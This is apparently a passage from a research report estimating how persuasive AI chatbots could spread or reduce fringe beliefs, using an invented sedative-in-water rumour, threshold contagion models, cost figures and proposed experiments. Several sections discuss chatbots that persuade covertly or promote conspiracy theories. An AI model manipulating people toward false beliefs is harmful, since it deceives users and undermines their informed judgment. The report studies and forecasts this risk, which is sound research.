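The same curious people might be getting accurate answers. An ordinary chatbot usually has no instructions to persuade, but its answers may change beliefs anyway. In *Just the facts*, one version of the AI wasn't asked to persuade, only to supply relevant facts and counterarguments. Participants' belief in their conspiracy theories fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the AI was trying to persuade them.

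The answers don't have to be very long either. Another version had to keep its replies as short as it could while still being persuasive. It wrote an average of 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, but was not detectably less effective. Only the version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments clearly did worse.

Zu found that people mostly ask chatbots for information and seldom argue with them, so everyday questions resemble these conversations in one important way. But someone who asks a single question may get only a brief verdict. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, talking with an AI reduced confidence in claims of election fraud more than simply being told the claim was wrong. Whether the AI tailored its arguments to participants' information or to their values made no significant difference.

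Public fact-checking could get round the exposure problem, because people can see a chatbot's answer even if they would never have asked for it. On X, users can ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true, and others reading the thread see the reply. Researchers studied this practice during Portugal's 2025 election, in work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. In threshold terms, one user's question can add a sceptical voice to many other people's feeds. A wrong answer would spread in the same way, and an answer that contradicts a close-knit group of believers might only convince them that the chatbot is biased.

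No published field experiment appears to have measured whether ordinary chatbot use, or fact-checking by chatbots on social media, reduces belief in fringe claims. The benefit depends on what people would have done otherwise as well as on how accurate the chatbot's answers are. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. A resident who would have found the water company's test results through a search engine gains little by asking a chatbot instead, but one who would have asked a forum full of believers could gain a great deal.

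## How could the effect on a whole society be forecast?

A forecaster would need to know how many people discuss a fringe claim with an AI, what share of them it convinces, how many stay convinced and how many other people each new believer persuades. Experiments give rough values for the share convinced and how many stay convinced. The number of people each new believer persuades is the weakest part of any forecast, because it depends on how many believers a person must encounter before adopting the belief, which nobody has measured for a fringe belief.

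### Direct converts

The simplest part of the forecast is a multiplication:

direct converts = population × share exposed × share converted × share who stay converted

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 5 per cent of whom already believe that water companies add a sedative to the supply, and a fifth of adults use a chatbot that promotes the rumour. Kalla provides two possible effects: 0.36 standard deviations for one openly persuasive conversation, and 0.034 for eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly.

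These shifts would convert fewer people to a fringe claim than they did on Kalla's policy question, because most people start much further from believing it. If strength of belief follows a bell curve and the top 5 per cent are believers, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations raises the share of believers by 4.9 percentage points, and a shift of 0.034 raises it by 0.36 points.

| Input | Laboratory-style effect | Field effect | Basis |
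|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10 million | 10 million | Invented |
| Share exposed | 20% | 20% | Invented |
| Share converted | 4.9% | 0.36% | Kalla's effects, with an assumed bell curve |
| Share who stay converted | 40% | 40% | Month-long follow-up on British policies |
| Lasting converts | 39,200 | 2,880 | |

The results differ nearly fourteenfold, slightly more than the effects themselves, because a larger shift reaches a more crowded part of the bell curve.

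"Exposed" means something different in each column. For the laboratory-style effect, it means having a full conversation about the rumour. For the field effect, it means only using the biased chatbot, and most of those users never mention the water company. The field effect already reflects this, so multiplying it by the share of people who raise the subject would count that twice.

The field figure is also very uncertain. Kalla's result is compatible with no effect, or with an effect of about 0.12 standard deviations, which would produce 11,000 lasting converts. Some of the covert effect had probably faded by the end of the eight weeks, so keeping only 40 per cent of it may understate the lasting effect.

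Figures from ordinary politics can mislead even more. In the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI. Applying that rate to everyone exposed who doesn't already believe the rumour would give about 365,000 lasting converts, more than nine times the laboratory-style estimate.

Safeguards can change the forecast's inputs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's aim roughly halved the shift in views on ordinary policies. If disclosure also halved the shift for fringe beliefs, the share converted would fall from 4.9 to 2.1 per cent.

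An AI that argued against the rumour with the same force would lower the share of believers among its users from 5 to 2.2 per cent. After the same fading, the country would have 22,000 fewer believers. Promotion adds more believers than debunking removes because more people are just short of believing than just past that point. This follows from the assumed bell curve. Debunking could still outweigh promotion if its effects last longer.

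### The price of a conversation

Chen and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. The comparison is much less certain than it looks from these figures.

To estimate the cost of getting people to talk, they advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. They assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in their survey experiment, so persuading one voter would take 20 conversations and cost $74. Offering people $1 to talk reduced the estimated cost to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, reduced it to $48.

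Only 73 of the 8,253 users who saw the paid offer sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes.

The estimated cost per persuaded voter for traditional campaigning depends on a guess about how well video advertisements work outside experiments. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of the experimental effect would remain. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14 per cent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1 per cent. With the median, video advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than a chatbot.

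The researchers didn't reduce the chatbot's effect at all, although they found signs that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. If chatbots also kept only 14 per cent of their experimental effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per voter.

Newer models are more persuasive. In an experiment that began in August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The chatbots in the earlier study had an effect of about 13 points. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per voter would fall by about a third, but people would be no more willing to start a conversation.

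Under the laboratory-style assumptions, about 2 per cent of conversations about the sedative rumour would produce a lasting convert. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, each convert would cost roughly $120 to $190. Whether that is expensive depends on how many other people each convert persuades.

### Adding onward spread

Let R be the average number of people each new believer persuades, like the reproduction number of a disease. If D people convert directly, they persuade D × R others, who persuade D × R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, these numbers add up to

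total adopters = D × 1/(1 − R)

| R | Multiplier | Total, laboratory-style effect | Total, field effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.43 | 56,000 | 4,100 |
| 0.35 | 1.54 | 60,300 | 4,400 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 392,000 | 28,800 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 784,000 | 57,600 |

Raising R by 0.05 hardly changes the total number of believers when R is low, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total. The field effect with an R of 0.95 produces about as many believers as the laboratory-style effect with an R of 0.30. Better persuasion experiments alone therefore won't make the forecast precise.

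An AI could also change R without converting anyone itself. Suppose 10,000 people a year pick up the rumour from sources unrelated to AI. With an R of 0.90, they lead to 100,000 believers in total. If AI conversations make the people around them a little more receptive and R rises to 0.95, the total becomes 200,000. A chatbot that made those people more sceptical could lower both R and the total.

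People convinced by an AI may be less persuasive than other believers. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, promoting a conspiracy theory barely changed what participants were willing to post. If each direct convert persuades R₁ people, while later believers persuade R, the total is

total adopters = D × (1 + R₁/(1 − R))

With an R of 0.90 and an R₁ of 0.45, the multiplier is 5.5 instead of 10.

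Measuring R precisely would be difficult. If the number of people each believer persuades varies purely by chance, estimating an R of 0.90 to within 0.025 would require following about 5,500 believers. More believers would be needed if a few enthusiasts do most of the persuading.

### Why thresholds break the multiplier

The multiplier applies only if R stays the same as the belief spreads. In a complex contagion, R changes because each new believer brings other people closer to their thresholds. At any moment, R is the slope of F, the curve that gives the share of people whose thresholds have been met.

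The multiplier can fail badly, as it does for Easton and Weston, the invented towns with average thresholds of 25 and 30 per cent. Suppose an AI permanently converts 0.5 per cent of residents, chosen at random.

| | Weston | Easton |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption before the AI | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| R at that level | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Adoption predicted by the multiplier | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Adoption in the threshold model | 1.3% | nearly 100% |

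R rises as more people adopt the belief, and once it passes 1 the belief can spread without further help. The current value of R doesn't show how close that point is. A forecaster who measured R in Easton would find it well below 1 and expect a small increase, even if Easton were close to that point.

The 39,200 direct converts in the invented country are about 0.4 per cent of its adults, close to the share that tips Easton. If the whole country behaved like Easton, a small error in this estimate could change the forecast from a rumour that stays rare to one that reaches almost everyone. With the field estimate of 0.03 per cent, the country would be well short of tipping.

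### How much an assumed threshold can matter

A model of COVID-19 in *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation* (2025) shows this sensitivity on a larger scale. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues started with more than 2 million American Twitter users and identified those who had shared likely misinformation about vaccines. They assumed that other users became misinformed once a certain number of the accounts they retweeted were misinformed. They then simulated an epidemic among about 20 million people, using data on voting and travel to place misinformed people in realistic locations.

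The researchers tried thresholds from 1 to 20. When they lowered the threshold from 20 to 1, an additional 14 per cent of the population became infected over the epidemic, a relative increase of 32 per cent. Six times as many people were infected at the peak, which came about two weeks earlier. Most of the change occurred at low thresholds, since few additional users became misinformed when the threshold was above 10.

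DeVerna and colleagues present these as best and worst cases. They assumed that a misinformed person was certain to pass on the virus during a contact, while anyone else had a 1 per cent chance. They also assumed that exposure to misinformation causes risky behaviour and that everyone has the same threshold.

In one respect, the model may understate how much thresholds matter. Misinformation spread for only one step, so people who became misinformed could not misinform others. With more steps, a small difference in thresholds could determine whether the spread continued.

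### Measuring thresholds with choices

Records of past adoption rarely show a person's threshold. Someone who installed an app after 30 per cent of their friends had done so might have been willing at 10 per cent but slow to act. A person who never installed it might have needed 60 per cent, or might have refused whatever their friends did.

Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, instead measured thresholds with hypothetical choices. Their experiments on carbon capture policies and messaging apps are the ones Hitz and colleagues later repeated with AI agents. The policy experiment had 296 participants and the app experiment had 300. Each participant made 14 or 15 choices, and the options' features and support among friends varied each time.

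Someone who repeatedly accepts a more expensive policy because more friends support it gives friends' support a lot of weight. The researchers estimated this weight from each participant's choices, then calculated thresholds with the formula that Hitz and colleagues later used.

Suppose a resident needs 0.9 units of influence from friends to adopt the sedative rumour, and each percentage point of friends who believe it adds 0.02 units. The resident's threshold, the share of friends who must believe the rumour before the resident does, is 0.9 divided by 0.02, or 45 per cent. If a conversation with an AI adds 0.2 units, friends need to supply only 0.7, and the threshold falls to 35 per cent. For a resident who gives friends only a quarter of that weight, the same conversation would lower the threshold from 180 to 140 per cent. The share of friends who believe the rumour cannot exceed 100 per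 cent, so this resident would not adopt it with or without the conversation.

Tanase and colleagues checked the estimates by repeatedly leaving out one choice, calculating thresholds from the rest and predicting the missing answer. Their thresholds gave clearly better predictions than random ones, though random thresholds are easy to beat.

Friends' support could change only 20 per cent of participants' decisions about policies, compared with 61 per cent of their decisions about apps. In the other cases, participants would adopt the policy or app without any friends' support, or refuse it even if all their friends supported it. The difference is probably because apps are more useful when friends have them.

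If fringe beliefs resemble the policies, social reinforcement may matter to relatively few people. Suppose 2 per cent of a town would believe the rumour without support, and another 20 per cent have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Belief would settle at 2.5 per cent. If 61 per cent had such thresholds, it would settle at 5.1 per cent. Neither town could tip, because tipping requires many people's thresholds to lie close together. Researchers studying fringe beliefs would therefore need to measure where thresholds cluster, as well as how many people respond to others.

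The method is also less suited to beliefs, because people can't simply choose to believe that the water contains a sedative the way they can choose to install an app. So an experiment should show people real endorsements and then measure what they believe, instead of asking which claim they would pick. Who endorses the claim matters too, since a trusted sister may influence someone more than three acquaintances do.

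### An experiment that varies both kinds of influence

The decisive experiment would randomly assign participants to see endorsements of a claim from zero to four people. Within each group, it would also randomly assign whether the AI they talked to promoted the claim, argued against it or discussed a neutral subject. The sample would need to include people who start out trusting the accepted account, because earlier experiments left them out.

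Researchers could avoid fake endorsers by collecting statements from people who really hold the belief and randomly choosing how many each participant sees. Some should come from the participant's friends or neighbours, because strangers may be less persuasive.

The table uses the S-shaped curve from the start of the report to show two possible results. In one, the AI replaces a human endorser. In the other, it raises adoption by 5 percentage points regardless of how many people endorse the claim.

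| Human endorsers | Neutral conversation | AI replaces one endorser | AI adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| 2 | 7% | 30% | 12% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% | 35% |
| 4 | 53% | 59% | 58% |

With one endorser, the two results are almost the same. With two, they are easy to tell apart.

Researchers would fit a curve to the neutral group and test whether the same curve, shifted sideways, fits the other groups. If it does, the size of the shift is the number of endorsers the AI replaces. If the AI instead changes the curve's steepness or height, describing its effect with a single number would be misleading.

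A large shift would be easy to detect, but small ones matter too. If the AI had the same effect as a tenth of an endorser, adoption among people with three endorsers would rise from 30 to 33 per cent. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 3,800 people in each of the two groups compared.

The average shift would still not show how the effect differed between people. To estimate how far each person's threshold moved, researchers could ask participants before and after the conversation whether they would adopt the belief at each level of support, as Lazzaro and colleagues did with their urns. The answers would be hypothetical, so researchers should check them against what people do when they see actual endorsements.

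The experiment should record private belief, public endorsement and sharing separately, immediately and a month later. Leaving people with a harmful false belief for a month would be unethical. Researchers could instead use true but little-known claims that sound like conspiracy theories, although these may be easier to support with evidence than false ones.

Researchers could then measure onward spread by copying Centola's health forum experiment. They would build matched networks, give an AI to people in half of the networks, and count how many further adopters each new adopter produces. Each network would count as one observation, so this stage would need many networks as well as many people.

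### Simulating people with language models

Current language models are poor substitutes for human participants in this kind of forecast, though they would be much cheaper. In the policy choices, the agents that Hitz and colleagues tested gave friends' support several times as much weight as people did. Hitz and colleagues warn that forecasts using such agents may systematically overestimate how far an idea will spread.

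More recent models have different problems. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three subjects, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, tried to predict each person's final answer.

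When the models knew a person's starting view, five of the six showed no systematic lean. But they changed their simulated views more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. They could not produce realistic starting views from a person's demographic details and personality. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could build up over several rounds, even if a simulation starts with real data.

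A few large changes can tip Easton when many small ones do not, so a simulation that mistakenly replaces large changes with small ones could miss the tipping point.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) points out that language models also tend to vary less than people. Suppose a simulation of Easton gets the average threshold right but gives the thresholds a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 12. When an AI lowers every threshold by one point, belief rises from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent in the simulated town, whereas it rises to nearly 100 per cent in the original Easton. The simulation would underestimate the danger, even though some agents tend to follow friends too readily.

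*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared 12 open-weight models with people in five well-known experiments. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, 8 of the 11 models with usable results started at roughly the human level, but none finished there. Swapping the order of two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

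Models may also have read about the experiments they are meant to reproduce. Bin Tareaf tested this with a bargaining game in which a player who refused an offer received 40 points anyway, so refusing any lower offer earned more points. Only one model set its cut-off at 40, and three had no cut-off at all. Bin Tareaf concludes that such simulations can support only exploratory claims. The models were fairly small, so stronger ones may do better.

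A simulation can match a group's overall behavior and still forecast poorly. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes groups of agents that resembled human groups overall even though the individual agents did not behave like people. Such a simulation might reproduce how a belief spread in the past but fail when an AI changes some people's thresholds for adopting it.

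Tests of persuasion can have the same flaw. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), AI models tried to persuade a voter played by OpenAI's o4-mini, and nearly all succeeded more than half the time. Forecasters should not use that success rate as the share of people an AI would convert. Simulations can help researchers find errors in an experiment's design, but the thresholds in a forecast need to come from data on people.

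### Learning from real societies

Companies often release chatbots or new features in some countries before others. Researchers could compare changes in fringe beliefs in countries that got a release early with changes in countries that got it later. This comparison would reflect ordinary use better than an experiment with paid participants. No published study appears to have done this for fringe beliefs.

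If beliefs spread across borders, believers in the early country might persuade people in the late one, making the difference between them look too small. Countries also differ in their news, politics and access to other chatbots. The researchers might also stop too soon, because belief in a place like Easton rises slowly before it surges.

Repeated surveys could track a belief for longer, but ordinary surveys are too small to detect the expected change. When 5 per cent of people hold a belief, a survey of 2,000 has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The 39,200 lasting converts from the laboratory-style effect would raise belief by 0.4 points. Detecting this reliably would require two surveys of about 50,000 people each. For the field effect, each survey would need about 9 million people, almost the whole adult population.

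Following the same people over time would help. Researchers could also survey more of the people who ask chatbots about fringe claims, but they would need a comparable group who did not use a chatbot. Without one, people already moving towards a belief might appear to have been persuaded by the AI. Even a few careless respondents ticking boxes at random can also seriously distort the estimate for a rare belief.

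Experts could also forecast the effect, but their record is poor. The specialists consulted by Chen and colleagues disagreed widely even about a familiar kind of advertisement, and most of the researchers who tried to predict Conlon and Schwardmann's result got its direction wrong.

Forecasting questions would be more useful if they covered things researchers can measure soon, such as how many people discuss a named claim with a chatbot in a given month. When forecasting how many people will end up believing a claim, forecasters should give a probability for each of several outcomes. If a rumour believed by 5 per cent of people has a 95 per cent chance of staying at that level and a 5 per cent chance of reaching 80 per cent, the probability-weighted average is about 9 per cent, which is a poor guide to either outcome.

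### Warning signs

A forecaster could first watch for changes in exposure, such as a sharp rise in the share of chatbot conversations that mention a particular fringe claim. Campaigns that text voters with AI, such as those described by CBS News, also increase the number of people who might encounter a persuasive chatbot. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview by Britain's AI Security Institute, mentions reports of extremist groups using AI to expand recruitment. These reports show that such groups are trying to reach people, but not how many they convince.

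Regular tests of popular chatbots could track the share of conversations in which they promote the claim. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, so a successor that complied would be worrying, while a more accurate or less agreeable model would be encouraging.

The most direct way to detect a falling threshold would be to ask new believers how many people they knew who held the belief before they adopted it. If more and more of them had known nobody, and had instead discussed the claim with an AI, the AI might be replacing human endorsers. People's memories are unreliable, so recording friends' beliefs in advance would give better evidence. If believers appeared in many unconnected communities, that would fit the same explanation, but a popular video could also produce that pattern.

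A population near its tipping point should also recover more slowly from a brief surge. After three rounds, less than 1 per cent of a small surge remains in Weston, compared with 38 per cent in Easton. If Easton's average threshold fell from 25 to 24.8 per cent, 54 per cent of the surge would remain, even though the town had not tipped. A rumour that takes longer to fade after each news story might therefore deserve attention. In real data, other changes, such as more or less news coverage, could easily hide this signal.

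### Values for three outcomes

The effect depends on which side chatbots take as well as how persuasive they are. Under the earlier assumptions, about 2 per cent of conversations promoting the rumour create a lasting believer, and 1.1 per cent of those arguing against it remove one. If every chatbot takes a side, the number of believers grows if more than about 36 per cent of conversations promote the rumour. If the effect of debunking did not fade, that threshold would rise to 58 per cent.

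The table applies these rates to the invented country, where 5 per cent of adults believe the rumour at the start. The first two rows and the values of R are assumptions.

| | Net harm | Net benefit | No visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who discuss the rumour with an AI | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Conversations in which the AI promotes it | 60% | 5% | 60% |
| Lasting change from conversations | 15,000 more believers | 19,000 fewer | 1,500 more |
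| R | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Change after onward spread | 150,000 more | up to 190,000 fewer | 2,000 more |
| Final share of adults who believe | 6.5% | as low as 3.1% | 5.0% |

The estimated benefit is an upper limit because people may persuade others before an AI changes their own minds. The benefit also depends on whether sceptical people are willing to ask, or whether believers accept answers they dislike.

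The low exposure in the last column fits the existing evidence best. Tadepalli found few signs of AI persuasion in elections or influence operations, and Simon lists the difficulty of getting people's attention as one of several obstacles. But neither measured R for a fringe belief, and the R of 0.30 is invented. With an R of 0.90, the same conversations would add 15,000 believers instead of 2,000. That is still 0.15 per cent of the population, too few for an ordinary survey to detect.

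All three outcomes rely on the multiplier, so they assume the country is far from a tipping point. None would be a safe forecast for a population like Easton.
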